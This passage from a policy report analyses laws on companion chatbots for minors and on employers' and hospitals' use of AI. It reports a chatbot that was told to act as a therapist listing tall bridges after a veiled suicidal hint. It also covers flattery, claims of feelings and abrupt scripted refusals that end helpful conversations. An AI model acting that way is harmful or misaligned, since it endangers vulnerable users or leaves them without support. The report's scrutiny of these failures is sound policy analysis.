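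| Memory | No limit | Off by default, with exceptions from age 16 | No use of personal matters from earlier sessions | Users can delete their chats |
| Outside check | None | Audit from 2029 | None | Report to the provincial regulator |
| Largest fine or civil penalty | None, but injured users can sue | $15,000 per child for each intentional violation | $25,000 per violation | 200,000 yuan (about $30,000) |

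Illinois restricts the use of AI in therapy. Since August 2025, only licensed professionals there may conduct therapy offered to the public. Therapists may use AI for paperwork and, with conditions, for some supporting tasks, but may not let it make therapeutic decisions or communicate with clients as a therapist. Each violation carries a fine of up to $10,000.

Like medical device law, the Illinois law can miss an app that discusses a user's depression but is marketed as a friend rather than a therapist. Adam's Law partly closes this gap for children. It requires operators to take reasonable measures to stop a companion chatbot from trying to diagnose or treat a child, unless the FDA regulates the chatbot as a medical device for that purpose.

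### Telling users that it is a machine

The oldest and cheapest safeguard is a notice that the user is talking to AI. SB 243 requires one if a reasonable person would otherwise think they were talking to a human, and the EU and China have similar rules. A regulator can check for the notice in a few minutes.

A notice that a chatbot is software protects people who would otherwise mistake it for a person, but a teenager who opens ChatGPT already knows that it is software. In the 1960s Joseph Weizenbaum, who built the early chatbot ELIZA, was disturbed to find that people confided in it even when they knew how simple the program was. There is little evidence that a notice alone prevents emotional dependence.

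A notice that a chatbot is an AI is also unconvincing if the chatbot's next message reads "I missed you today". Newer rules therefore cover what the chatbot says as well as the notice. Adam's Law requires operators to take reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from telling a child that it is conscious or capable of emotion. In China, a provider that notices signs of excessive dependence must show the user a prominent reminder that the replies come from AI.

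### Detecting a crisis

A typical crisis system scores each message for signs of suicidal intent. If the score passes a threshold, the app displays a crisis line and may give the chatbot different instructions. SB 243 requires operators to refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service and to publish details of their protocol. From July 2027, they must also report each year how many referrals they made.

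Neither California law specifies what share of crises the system must detect, and the share it does detect can't be calculated from the number of referrals. If one company reports 50,000 referrals and another 5,000, the first may have a better detector, more false alarms or more users in distress.

Detectors fail most easily when people do not state what they mean. Morrin and colleagues describe a test in which the user mentioned losing a job and then asked for a list of tall bridges. GPT-5, which the testers had told to act as a therapist, supplied the list. A detector's trigger can also be faulty. For example, the ChatGPT Health banner disappeared when a suicidal patient mentioned normal blood results.

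Risk that builds slowly is harder still. Suppose a teenager sends 50 ambiguous messages over two months and a detector has a 2% chance of flagging each one. If the chances were independent, it would flag at least one with probability:

1 − 0.98⁵⁰ = 0.64

But they are not independent. If the detector doesn't recognise this teenager's way of hinting, it will probably miss all 50. A system that reviewed the two months together could detect that the hints were becoming more frequent, but it would have to keep and analyse far more of a private conversation.

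Tests are starting to cover longer exchanges. Morrin and colleagues describe Psychosis-bench, which runs 12-turn scenarios and scores whether the chatbot confirms a delusion, assists with something harmful or offers help. SIM-VAIL combines five psychiatric vulnerabilities with six things a user might want, such as reassurance about a false belief, in conversations of up to ten turns. Both improve on tests of single replies, but their conversations are still far shorter than the spirals that clinicians describe.

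### What to do once a crisis is detected

Many chatbots respond to talk of suicide with a standard script and a refusal to continue. Critics object that this can end a conversation that was helping. Morrin and colleagues point to evidence from psychotherapy, where abrupt endings are associated with worse outcomes, and from crisis lines, where people often improve during the call. They acknowledge that this evidence doesn't prove that any particular chatbot rule is harmful. However, some users in the interviews described earlier felt rejected by safety messages.

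This is a good argument against refusing to talk but a weak one against the laws, because a chatbot can give a referral and keep talking. It could show the number of the American crisis line, 988, while asking whether the person is safe and whether anyone is nearby. A company worried about lawsuits may still prefer to refuse, since a short script is easier to defend than an hour of improvised support.

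Adam's Law goes further if the operator determines that there is a credible and imminent threat of suicide or self-harm. The operator must then do at least one of two things:

- notify a parent whose account is linked to the child's, unless this risks serious harm to the child;
- give the child a quick way to connect directly with a crisis line.

Because operators have this choice, the law does not guarantee parents a warning. An operator that provides the connection does not also have to tell a parent at that point, even if the teenager never uses it. The operator must notify a parent, if practicable, once it knows that the child has died or seriously self-harmed because of the conversations.

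China's rule is stricter. A provider that finds clear signs that a user's life is in danger must intervene and promptly contact the user's guardian or emergency contact, even if the user is an adult. The rule has no express exception for users whose guardian is the source of the danger. The December 2025 draft also required companies to bring in human operators in cases of suicide or self-harm (Geopolitechs, *What's in China's first drafts rules to regulate AI companion addiction?*), but the final text omits this. Human operators could have judged ambiguous cases better than a threshold can, although a service with millions of users would need many of these operators.

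Many young people who ask a chatbot for mental health advice tell nobody else about it, and some might stop writing honestly if they knew that their messages could alert a parent. Adam's Law nevertheless requires operators to tell children with linked accounts that their parents may be alerted, which is fairer than alerting parents secretly.

### Checking age

SB 243's extra protections apply only if the operator knows that a user is a minor, which gives operators a reason not to find out. Adam's Law removes most of this incentive by requiring operators to determine every user's age or give everyone the protections for children.

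For apps, the check relies on another California law. A phone's operating system collects the user's age when someone sets up the account, and passes an age bracket to each app that requests it: under 13, 13 to 15, 16 to 17, or adult. The app's developer never needs to see an identity document. The bracket is only as accurate as the age entered, so the check works better when a parent sets up the phone than when a teenager does.

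Websites often receive no such signal. According to Eichen and Leong, their operators will have to follow regulations that California's attorney general proposed in May. The proposal would let operators check age with an estimate from a photograph of the face, government identification, or cryptographic methods that reveal only whether someone is a minor. Ticking a box marked "I am over 18" would not be enough.

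OpenAI instead predicts age from behaviour, including the topics users discuss and the time of day they are active, as TechRepublic's *ChatGPT for Teens Adds New Safeguards — but Safety Gaps Remain* (2026) describes. OpenAI acknowledges that the system makes mistakes. Suppose that 100 of every 1,000 users are teenagers, and that a system identifies 90% of them but also wrongly flags 5% of adults:

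- Teenagers identified: 90
- Teenagers missed: 10
- Adults wrongly flagged: 45

A third of the flagged accounts would belong to adults, who would have to prove their age or accept a restricted product. A less sensitive system would flag fewer adults but would also miss more teenagers.

The objection that age checks reduce privacy is serious. Discord disclosed in October 2025 that a breach at a contractor may have exposed ID photos of about 70,000 users, some of whom had sent them to appeal a decision about their age. People who want to discuss suicidal thoughts or their sexuality may be especially unwilling to upload a passport first.

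New York's law requires companies to delete the information immediately after the check, with narrow legal exceptions. They must also offer at least one method that doesn't use government identification or that keeps the user anonymous to the company. California lets companies avoid checks by applying the protections to everyone, but few are likely to do so because adults would also lose features such as romantic role-play.

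New York's text defines a protected minor as someone the company actually knows to be under 18, but it also forbids the twelve features until the company has checked that a user isn't one. The Business Council's *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)*, a memo from a New York employers' group, called this combination contradictory in an earlier version of the bill. The final version still contains both parts, so a court may have to reconcile them.

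### Limiting time, memory and notifications

Some technical evidence supports time limits. Morrin and colleagues cite an analysis of more than 200,000 simulated conversations in which models performed worse over several turns than in a single turn. In 2023, Microsoft temporarily capped the length of conversations with its Bing chatbot after long ones had gone badly wrong.

SB 243's reminder is much weaker than a cap. A teenager who talks to a chatbot for two hours every night for six months spends about 360 hours with it and never reaches the three-hour reminder. Under Adam's Law, a child's session ends after an hour by default and the daily limit is two hours. The daily limit covers all the companion chatbots that one operator controls, so a child could still spend six hours a day on apps from three companies.

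Adam's Law also requires push notifications to be off by default for children. This prevents a chatbot from drawing a child back with a midnight message, and it barely affects anyone who already wanted to use the app.

Memory is a harder case. A chatbot that recalls a user's fears can bring them up again and reinforce them, and Morrin and colleagues suggest that memory and personalisation may sometimes do more harm than good. But forgetting can also be dangerous, as in the earlier example of fasting advice for someone with an ulcer.

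Adam's Law limits what a chatbot can remember but exempts information "necessary to ensure the child's safety", so a chatbot can take account of a suicidal message from last week. New York bars a chatbot from using what a minor said about their health or personal life more than 12 hours ago or in any earlier session, with no exception for safety. A company might argue that a separate crisis detector isn't part of the companion and so may use older messages. New York's attorney general should settle the question quickly through regulations, which the law allows, because the current wording could discourage companies from connecting warning signs across several days.

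California's limit also has a gap, because users aged 16 or older can return to a stored conversation if the company doesn't use it to build a lasting profile of them. A 16-year-old, as Adam Raine was, could therefore continue one conversation night after night, as long as each session was short enough.

### Barring features that foster dependence

Adam's Law lists 14 chatbot behaviours towards children that operators must take reasonable measures to prevent. A chatbot should not express romantic interest, encourage a child to rely on it for emotional support, discourage breaks, or suggest that the child must spend money to keep the relationship going. It should also avoid praise that is "disproportionate to the context". China bans virtual partners and virtual relatives for all minors.

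These rules target sycophancy and simulated intimacy. A developer can test for both by simulating conversations and counting how often the chatbot flatters the user or claims a special bond. There is no good evidence yet on how much such bans improve teenagers' health. Studies link heavy chatbot use with loneliness but don't show which features, if any, cause the loneliness.

New York's list is shorter but stricter. A chatbot may not flatter a minor, present anything as its personal opinion, or ask unprompted questions about feelings. A single sentence could break the law, whereas a California operator can argue in its defense that it took reasonable measures. For example, if a pupil asks for help with an essay and the chatbot replies, "Great start! I think your second paragraph is stronger," the reply could count as both flattery and a personal opinion. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy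 Forum told the Associated Press that the law leaves it unclear "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins" (Levy, 2026, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*).

The ban on unprompted questions about feelings could also rule out useful questions. If a teenager stops halfway through a maths problem and writes "what's the point", a good tutor would ask if they were all right. A company could argue that a chatbot asking the same question would be responding directly to the message, but a cautious company might program it to carry on with the maths.

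### Parental controls

OpenAI lets a parent link their account to a teenager's, set quiet hours, turn off saved memories and receive warnings in some high-risk situations, but parents can't read the conversations. Meta went further in April 2026 by showing supervising parents the topics their teenager had raised with its chatbot in the previous seven days, according to Dawan Africa's *OpenAI unveils ChatGPT for Teens with stronger safety controls*.

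These controls work only if a parent knows about the account and links it. TechRepublic reported that the Family Online Safety Institute tested OpenAI's earlier controls in November 2025 with a simulated teenage account and found weaknesses, including delays before settings took effect and exposure to risky content. For its current product, OpenAI still warns that some changes apply only to new conversations.

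Adam's Law sensibly requires limits on time, memory and notifications to be on by default and lets only a parent change them, so a child without a linked parent keeps all of them. Parents of children under 16 must also be able to turn off access altogether. These controls don't help if a child opens a second account as an adult, so they depend heavily on the age check.

### Assessment before release and outside audits

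From July 2027, a California operator that admits children must assess the risks to them before it releases a new or substantially modified companion chatbot. It must summarise its test results, explain its methods and, if it used only public benchmarks, justify that choice. This justification is useful because developers can train a model to do well on a public test. The operator must then take measures that reasonably reduce the risks it found.

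Nobody has to approve the assessment, and the law sets no pass mark. China requires more at this stage. Providers must send a safety assessment to the provincial internet regulator when they launch a service, and again when they reach 1 million registered users or 100,000 monthly users. App stores must check that an app has completed the process before listing it. But Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) notes that the largest fine is only about $30,000. The power to suspend a service is a much greater threat to a big company.

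In California, chatbots already on the market must have their first outside audit by 1 January 2029 and another every two years. Auditors will check whether the operator has followed policies that comply with the law, and will describe how the operator tested its safeguards. The operator pays the auditor and sends the attorney general a summary. The attorney general can obtain the full report only for cause and must keep it confidential.

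Companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue are exempt from audits until 2032. This helps small firms that could not easily afford an audit, but it probably also exempts many specialised companion apps, where the emotional risk may be greatest.

Legislators weakened the bill during the year. Successive summaries by CalMatters (2026) show that they removed punitive damages, an annual public report on the audits, and a general duty to ensure that a chatbot posed no unreasonable risk of harm to a minor. That duty would have been vague, but it could have covered dangers that nobody thought to list. Families can still rely on ordinary liability law for those dangers.

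### What companies did before the law required it

Some protections came before any of these laws. OpenAI wrote in August 2025 that it had trained its models since early 2023 not to give instructions for self-harm, and that ChatGPT directed suicidal users in the United States to the 988 crisis line. Raine's case suggests that these protections could fail over a long conversation.

Most protections for teenagers came after lawsuits and bills. OpenAI launched parental controls in September 2025, about a month after Raine's parents sued it. That November, Character.AI, a popular companion app, stopped under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its characters, also after families had sued. No American law required this restriction, which went further than either California law.

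OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (18 August 2026) announced a separate experience for users aged 13 to 17, with break reminders and new warnings to parents about eating disorders. OpenAI's rules also say the model should not use romantic language with teenagers, encourage emotional dependence or imply that it has feelings. Adam's Law will require much of this from July 2027.

The timing suggests that OpenAI was responding to legal pressure as well as acting voluntarily. The California legislature passed Adam's Law on 31 August, less than two weeks after the launch. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had tried to speak with Newsom about it the week before, according to Gizmodo's *Sam Altman Tried to Lobby Gavin Newsom*. In a letter to Newsom, OpenAI's vice president O'Leary called the bill "a strong framework" and said it preserved access to tools like ChatGPT for Teens.

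OpenAI had also helped shape the debate in January, when it and the advocacy group Common Sense Media (2026) merged their competing ballot measures on children's AI safety into one. A company can sincerely support a law while preferring a version its product already satisfies.

Commercial incentives can also work against these protections. In October 2025, OpenAI announced that it would allow erotica for verified adults. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's office complained in *OpenAI Announces “Erotica” for ChatGPT Days After Lobbying Against Child Safety Legislation* (2025) that this came less than 24 hours after the industry had defeated her stricter bill on children's chatbots. Keeping the erotica from teenagers would again depend on an imperfect age check.

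### Worse products and free speech

Bauer-Kahan's bill, AB 1064, would have barred companies from offering children a companion chatbot that was foreseeably capable of certain harmful behaviour (California Legislature, *AB 1064 (Bauer-Kahan)*, 2025). Newsom vetoed it, fearing that it could amount to a total ban for minors, since hardly any developer can rule out a harmful reply.

A related worry is that strict rules push teenagers to worse products. Suppose that rules halve the risk for teenagers who stay with regulated apps, while those who leave for an unregulated website face four times the original risk. If a share m of them leave, the average risk compared with before is:

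0.5 × (1 − m) + 4m

If 10% leave, the average falls to 0.85. If 20% leave, it rises to 1.2, and the rules do harm overall. The benefits and harms balance at about 14%. Nobody knows the real numbers, and the teenagers most attached to a chatbot may be the most likely to follow it elsewhere.

This is a reason to prefer rules that teenagers barely notice, such as requirements to turn off notifications or fix a crisis detector, over rules that make the product useless to them. It also strengthens the case for enforcing the rules against small and foreign apps. It is a poor reason to leave the largest services unregulated, because most teenagers probably won't search for an obscure replacement.

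Which rules survive in US courts may depend on the free-speech objection. In 2011 the Supreme Court struck down a California ban on selling violent video games to minors, because games are protected speech. In 2025 it upheld a Texas law that requires pornography sites to check visitors' ages. Courts have not settled whether a chatbot's output is speech. A federal judge in Florida declined to treat it as speech in May 2025, at an early stage of a lawsuit against Character.AI.

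If chatbot output counts as speech, New York's ban on personal opinions looks vulnerable, because it singles out one kind of statement and covers harmless ones. Rules on sexual content and on helping with suicide have a better chance of surviving. Limits on session length and notifications depend less on what the chatbot says, though opponents could argue that they restrict teenagers' access to information. Under both states' laws, if a court strikes down one part, the rest stays in force. Federal efforts to override state AI laws are a separate threat.

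### One crisis under three sets of rules

In an invented case, a 15-year-old downloads a companion app and enters a false birth year. For four months she talks to a character called Leo for two hours a night. In the third month she writes that everyone will be better off soon. In the fourth she describes a plan to kill herself.

| What happens | Company policy alone | SB 243 | Adam's Law, from July 2027 |
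|---|---|---|---|
| She gives a false age | The company treats her as an adult | The same, because it doesn't know she is a minor | It must use the phone's age signal or another check, or protect everyone |
| She talks to Leo every night | Whatever limits the company chose | No reminder | Two one-hour sessions a day at most; measures against romance and flattery; no notifications |
| She hints at suicide | A referral if the detector catches the hint | The same, but the company must have a published protocol | The same, but the company must have assessed the risk to children before its next major release |
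| She describes a plan | Whatever the policy promises | A referral to a crisis line | A referral, plus a warning to a linked parent or a direct connection to a crisis line |
| She is seriously injured | The company decides what records to keep | She can sue if a violation injured her, for at least $1,000 per violation | The company must notify a parent if practicable and keep the relevant chats for three years once it knows; she can sue for actual damages |

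Adam's Law makes the most difference before the crisis. If the age check works, Leo can't act as her boyfriend or message her at midnight, and she may never become so attached to the app. She could still spend about 240 hours with it over the four months, because the default limit allows two hours a night.

All three are weakest in the third month. Her hint contains no word that a simple detector would recognise, and no rule sets how often a company must catch such a message. Auditors could press companies on this from 2029, because auditors must report how a company tested its safeguards. A company that had tested only single messages would have to state that in writing.

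## Duties of employers and hospitals that use AI

The warehouse or hospital that buys an AI system, not the developer, decides where to use it, who works with it and how much time they have. Scheduling software that is harmless in a warehouse with enough staff can exhaust workers in a short-staffed one. The employer will also usually be the first to notice the harm, through sick leave, injury reports and resignations. If the law put duties only on developers, nobody would have to act on these signs.

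### What algorithmic management does to health

Algorithmic management means using software to allocate work, set its pace or monitor the people doing it. The evidence on its health effects is strongest for scheduling. For *Consequences of Routine Work-Schedule Instability for Worker Health and Well-Being* (2019), Daniel Schneider and Kristen Harknett surveyed 27,792 hourly workers at large American shops and restaurant chains. Workers with unstable schedules reported more psychological distress and worse sleep, and instability was more strongly linked to both than low pay was. However, people in poor health may end up in the jobs with the worst schedules, so the survey can't establish that unstable schedules caused these problems.

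Joan Williams and colleagues randomly assigned 28 stores of the clothing chain Gap either to introduce steadier shifts, with more consistent start times and easier swaps, or to carry on largely as before. Their *Stable Scheduling Study*, published in 2018 and 2019, found that sleep quality improved by 6% to 8% and median sales rose by 7% in the stores that changed. The experiment tested shifts rather than software, but erratic shifts probably disturb sleep whether a manager or an algorithm sets them.

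The best-known figures on work pace come from *The "Injury-Productivity Trade-off"*, a December 2024 report by the majority staff of a US Senate committee. It found that Amazon's warehouses recorded over 30% more injuries than the industry average in 2023, and described internal company research that linked faster work to more injuries. Amazon called the report selective and outdated, and said a later internal review had found the research unsound. The comparison of injury rates can't separate the effect of pace targets from the effects of heavier goods or more diligent record-keeping.

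Monitoring by itself seems to do less harm than many critics assume. Rudolf Siegel, Cornelius König and Veronika Lazar combined 70 samples of workers in a 2022 meta-analysis, *The impact of electronic monitoring on employees' job satisfaction, stress, performance, and counterproductive work behavior*. The correlation between monitoring and stress was 0.11, so monitoring accounted for only about 1% of the differences in stress between people. Monitoring had practically no relation to performance, which weakens the business case for it. An average like this covers both a camera at a shop door and a scanner that times every movement, and the scanner could be much more harmful.

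There is less evidence on newer AI tools. Unions NSW's *AI fails to reduce workloads as unpaid overtime becomes further entrenched* (2026) reported that AI had not reduced workloads for more than three-quarters of Australian workers, and that unpaid overtime had increased for one in eight since AI was introduced. These figures come from a union and don't measure injuries. *Digitisation, not dehumanisation* (Pekarek and Healy, 2026) points out that digital systems can also improve rosters and make managers' decisions less arbitrary. An employer therefore has to examine how its own system affects people.

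### The New South Wales Act

New South Wales was the first Australian state to pass a safety law specifically about digital work systems. The Digital Work Systems Act, passed on 12 February 2026, amends the state's general workplace safety law. NSW Parliament's *Work Health and Safety Amendment (Digital Work Systems) Bill 2026* (2026) defines a digital work system as "an algorithm, artificial intelligence, automation or online platform". This definition covers even a simple formula that ranks packers by speed, whether or not it counts as AI.

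The Act adds two duties, both limited to what is reasonably practicable. The broader one extends a business's primary duty of care, so that it must ensure that its use of digital work systems does not put workers' health and safety at risk. The narrower one, section 21A, applies the same standard to the allocation of work by such a system. Under section 21A, the business must also consider whether the allocation creates or results in:

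- excessive or unreasonable workloads;
- excessive or unreasonable metrics for assessing and tracking performance;
- excessive or unreasonable monitoring or surveillance;
- unlawful discrimination.

The Act does not define "excessive". *New AI related changes to NSW Work Health and Safety laws*, an analysis by the law firm Mallesons, suggests that employers start with existing codes of practice on fatigue and psychosocial hazards. A business that considers these four risks but leaves a dangerous workload in place does not satisfy section 21A, because its duty to protect workers is separate from its duty to consider the risks.

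Union officials with a safety entry permit also gain the power to require a business to give "reasonable assistance" with accessing and inspecting a digital work system. According to *Development of the Digital Work Systems Guidelines* by SafeWork NSW, the state regulator, they could already inspect any work system relevant to a suspected breach of safety law, including a digital one. But without help they may be unable to find anything in a system such as a scheduling program. Officials must give between 48 hours' and 14 days' notice and follow SafeWork NSW's guidelines. A company that refuses without a reasonable excuse faces a fine of up to A$66,770.

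These duties appear not to have started by early December 2026. The state's governor assented to the Act on 18 February, but SafeWork NSW's *Work Health and Safety Amendment (Digital Work Systems) Act 2026 (Amendment Act)* explains that only the provisions for preparing guidelines began then. The regulator expects the rest to start at least a month after it publishes the guidelines, and it must consult the public first. However, Holding Redlich's *NSW Digital Work Systems Act 2026* (2026), another law firm's note, says that only the union power has to wait for the guidelines and that the government could start the main duties at any time.

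SafeWork NSW describes the broader duty as a clarification of one that employers already have, which makes the delay less important. A warehouse operator whose schedule injures people can already be in breach of existing law. The Act's future is uncertain because the state's opposition parties have promised to repeal the changes if they win the next election, due in March 2027.

### Platform workers in Europe and beyond

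Many platforms treat couriers, drivers and others who get work through an app as self-employed, and workplace safety law often protects the self-employed less well than employees. The EU's Platform Work Directive, adopted in 2024, and a new convention from the International Labour Organization (ILO), the UN's labour agency, deal with this in different ways.

Article 12 of the directive requires platforms to evaluate the risks that their automated systems pose to workers, including accidents, psychosocial risks and ergonomic risks such as repetitive strain. Platforms must also introduce preventive measures, consult workers and check that their safeguards suit those risks. They may not use automated systems in ways that put "undue pressure" on workers or otherwise endanger their physical or mental health. For example, if an app allows a courier less time for deliveries whenever the courier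 arrives early, the platform would have to consider whether this encourages couriers to run red lights.

A weakness of Article 12 of the EU Platform Work Directive is that it protects only people with an employment relationship. The directive makes that relationship easier to establish by introducing a legal presumption of employment, which a platform can rebut. A courier who really is self-employed is covered by the directive's rules on transparency and human review but not by its safety rules. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put the directive into national law.

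The ILO adopted Convention 193, the *Convention concerning decent work in the platform economy* (2026), on 12 June 2026 by 406 votes to 8, with 36 abstentions. The United States and New Zealand voted against it and Britain abstained, according to Human Rights Watch (2026). The convention covers platform workers regardless of employment status, although a country may exclude limited categories after consulting employers and workers. Governments must take measures to prevent accidents and illness, and must specify what platforms and others are responsible for.

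Workers also gain a right to leave a situation they reasonably believe presents an imminent and serious danger, without "undue consequences". In *The ILO Decent Work in the Platform Economy Convention, 2026 (No. 193)*, De Stefano (2026) gives the example of a rider who stops delivering in severe weather, and argues that the platform's automated systems must not penalise the rider. De Stefano assisted the workers' side in the negotiations, but this reading is plausible because a fall in ranking can cost a rider as much as a fine.

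The convention's rules on automated systems protect workers' health less than its general safety rules do. Before hiring workers, platforms must tell them if such systems will monitor them or make decisions about them, and how far this will affect their working conditions. Governments must ensure "responsible use" of the systems, consistent with workers' fundamental rights, which include a safe workplace. On request, workers can get a written explanation of significant decisions that harm their working arrangements or access to work. They can get a review only if a decision withholds pay, suspends or closes their account, or ends their engagement. A rider whose app sets an impossible delivery time could perhaps demand an explanation but would have no clear right to a review.

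| | New South Wales Act | EU Platform Work Directive | ILO Convention 193 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whose health it protects | Anyone who works for a business, including contractors | Platform workers with an employment relationship | Platform workers of any status |
| Main duty on health | Ensure that digital systems don't put workers at risk, so far as is reasonably practicable | Evaluate and prevent risks from automated systems; no undue pressure | Governments must take measures to prevent injury and illness |
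| How workers can challenge a system | Union officials can inspect it with the business's help | Consultation; human review of important decisions | Written explanation; review of some decisions |
| Position in early December 2026 | Main duties apparently not in force | Deadline for national laws has just passed | Binds only countries that ratify it |

Ratification would make the convention legally binding on a country. Every ILO member must submit the convention to its national authorities, but they may decline to ratify it. A country that ratifies must carry out the convention through laws, collective agreements, court decisions or other means, and Ius Laboris' *ILO adopts global standard on platform work* (2026) notes that it must also report regularly on how it applies the convention. The convention enters into force twelve months after two countries have ratified it, so it could not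 have bound anyone before June 2027 even if two had ratified on the day of the vote. In September, unions in Mauritius were still pressing their government to ratify, according to BWI's *Mauritius*. Even after ratification, an injured rider would normally rely on the resulting national law.

Neither text covers a warehouse worker whose employer uses software to schedule its own staff, because the employer isn't a platform. In the EU, that worker depends on general workplace safety law and, if the scheduling software is classed as high-risk, on the AI Act.

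### Fixing the warehouse schedule

Suppose a warehouse has 200 pickers. Its software sets each week's target at the pace the fastest quarter of them reached the week before, and assigns early shifts to whoever is available, even people who finished late the night before.

The manager should start by examining what the software does rather than wait for complaints. By design, three-quarters of the pickers would miss the target if they worked as they had the previous week. If they respond by speeding up and the fastest quarter's pace rises by 2% a week, a target of 100 items an hour becomes 122 after ten weeks (100 × 1.02¹⁰). A picker who finishes at 11 p.m. and starts again at 6 a.m. has seven hours to travel, eat and sleep. The hazards are a target that keeps rising and rest periods that are too short. Testing whether the software predicts demand accurately would not reveal either hazard.

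Next, the manager needs to ask the pickers, preferably in a way that lets them answer anonymously. They may report problems that the software's records don't show. For example, they may skip the safe lifting technique to keep up, or the scanner may count a toilet break as idle time.

The manager can then change the system itself. The warehouse could set the target at a pace that an ergonomist considers sustainable for a whole shift, exclude breaks from the calculation, and stop the software from scheduling anyone with less than 11 hours' rest, the daily minimum in EU law. Telling staff to "work safely" while keeping the old target would leave the risk in place, as a disclaimer on a chatbot does. If the employer can't change these settings, it has to ask the supplier to change them, override the schedule by hand or stop using the system.

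Finally, the warehouse should record the hazards, what the pickers said, the changes and the results. Suppose back injuries fall from 12 in the six months before the change to 8 in the six months after. With only 20 injuries in total, chance alone would produce a fall at least this large about a quarter of the time. The manager should therefore also count more frequent events, such as short rest periods, missed breaks and reports of pain. Introducing the change in only some teams at first, chosen at random like the stores in the Gap experiment, would make the comparison fairer.

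Employers also need to repeat the assessment. Safe Work Australia, the national policy body, warns that even a routine update from a software supplier can change the risks, according to FoodProcessing's *WHS guidelines released on risks of AI in the workplace*. If an update restored the rising target, for example, the old assessment would no longer describe the system in use.

### Human oversight in hospitals

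The AI Act's most important duty for hospitals that deploy AI is to have competent people oversee high-risk systems. This duty will apply to emergency triage tools from December 2027 and to AI in medical devices from August 2028.

The Act divides duties between the developer and the deployer. Under Article 14, the developer must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. These people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. The developer must also enable them to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's advice.

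Article 26 requires the hospital to follow the instructions for use, assign oversight to people with the necessary "competence, training and authority", and support them. The hospital must monitor the system, tell the developer about risks and suspend use if the system may be dangerous. It must keep any of the system's automatic logs it controls for at least six months. An employer must also inform workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work.

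These duties apply only to high-risk systems, so they will often not cover an AI scribe. The hospital would still owe its patients proper care under ordinary medical law.

### What clinicians do with wrong advice

Human oversight reduces risk only if people notice when the system is wrong, and several experiments suggest that clinicians often don't.

For *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate how suspicious 50 mammograms looked, with suggestions from what they believed was an AI system. The researchers had made some of the suggestions wrong on purpose. The least experienced radiologists chose the right category in about 80% of cases when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. The most experienced did better with wrong suggestions, but still fell from 82% to 46%. The experiment had no group that read the scans without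 suggestions, so it can't show how many of the errors the wrong suggestions caused.

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), by Sarah Jabbour and colleagues, compared clinicians' accuracy with and without AI. The researchers gave 457 American hospital clinicians written cases of patients with acute breathing failure and asked for the cause. The clinicians' baseline accuracy, without AI, was 73%. A reasonably good model raised it by 2.9 percentage points. A model deliberately biased, for example to diagnose pneumonia in patients over 80 regardless of their symptoms, lowered accuracy by 11.3 points from the baseline.

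Some clinicians also saw an image highlighting the parts of the X-ray that had influenced the model. For the biased model, the image often highlighted irrelevant areas, which should have been a warning. Clinicians' accuracy still fell by 9.1 points, compared with 11.3 points without the images, a difference small enough to be due to chance. A developer that adds such explanations to satisfy Article 14 may therefore achieve very little.

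These results also show how little bad advice it takes to cancel the benefit of good advice. If a share p of patients belong to groups for which the model is biased, and the effects carry over to practice, the gains and losses balance when:

2.9 × (1 − p) = 11.3 × p, so p ≈ 0.20

A hospital where more than a fifth of patients were affected would do better without the model, despite having a clinician check every case.

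Training does not reliably stop doctors from following wrong AI advice. In a randomised trial in Pakistan, Ihsan Qazi and colleagues studied 44 doctors who had completed 20 hours of training in AI. Half could see advice from ChatGPT without errors, while the other half saw advice with deliberate mistakes in three of six cases. The second group's diagnostic scores were about 14 percentage points lower (*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 2025).

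All three experiments used an artificial setting and an AI that made mistakes more often than a decent product should. Doctors at work can re-examine the patient or ask a colleague. But rare errors may be harder to catch, because a doctor who has seen 200 correct suggestions in a row has little reason to doubt the next one.

Clinicians can do better with AI than alone. In MASAI, a Swedish trial with more than 105,000 women, breast screening with AI found 29% more cancers than standard screening and reduced radiologists' reading workload by 44%. The AI sorted scans by risk, and two radiologists still read the riskiest ones. The hospitals had reorganised the reading around the software instead of just asking a doctor to approve its output.

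### When oversight is real

A person who oversees an AI system needs time to check it. If a doctor sees 30 patients a day and needs two minutes to check each AI-written note, the checks take an hour a day. If the tool saves the doctor an hour of typing and the hospital fills that hour with six more appointments, the doctor has no time to check the notes. Article 26 doesn't mention time, but a regulator could reasonably treat it as part of the support that a hospital must give.

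The overseer also needs the authority to override the system. A nurse will often leave a triage score alone if overriding it at 3 a.m. requires a consultant's permission, or if their manager counts overrides as errors. Competence means knowing both the medicine and the particular system's weaknesses, which general training in AI doesn't teach.

Employers and hospitals that use AI must keep a usable alternative to it. If a hospital has dismissed the staff who used to triage patients, a doctor who distrusts the software may have no other way to do it. Staff who rely on AI can also lose their skills. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) compared colonoscopies done without AI before and after four Polish centres introduced it. The share in which doctors found a precancerous growth fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The study was observational, so other changes may have contributed, but hospitals should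 at least let staff keep practising without the tool.

If these conditions are missing, oversight mostly shifts blame to the person doing it. Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) calls a person who takes the blame for a system they barely control a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. A hospital puts doctors in this position if it makes them responsible for verifying every output but gives them no time to do so, and each click on "approve" then becomes evidence against them.

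Hospitals can check whether human oversight of an AI system works by adding known errors to a realistic simulation and counting how many staff catch. If staff catch 30 out of 100, the hospital should not count the human check as a strong safeguard in its risk estimate. The number of overrides is a much poorer measure, because clinicians who frequently override the system may be catching its mistakes or rejecting its good advice.

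### Guidance without penalties

Voluntary guidance includes many of the same measures. Safe Work Australia advises businesses to manage AI risks as they would any other risk, train staff and let them raise concerns. In September 2025 the Joint Commission, which accredits most American hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI, an industry group, recommended that hospitals set up AI governance, monitor their tools locally, train staff and report problems confidentially. When published, these recommendations were not a condition of accreditation.

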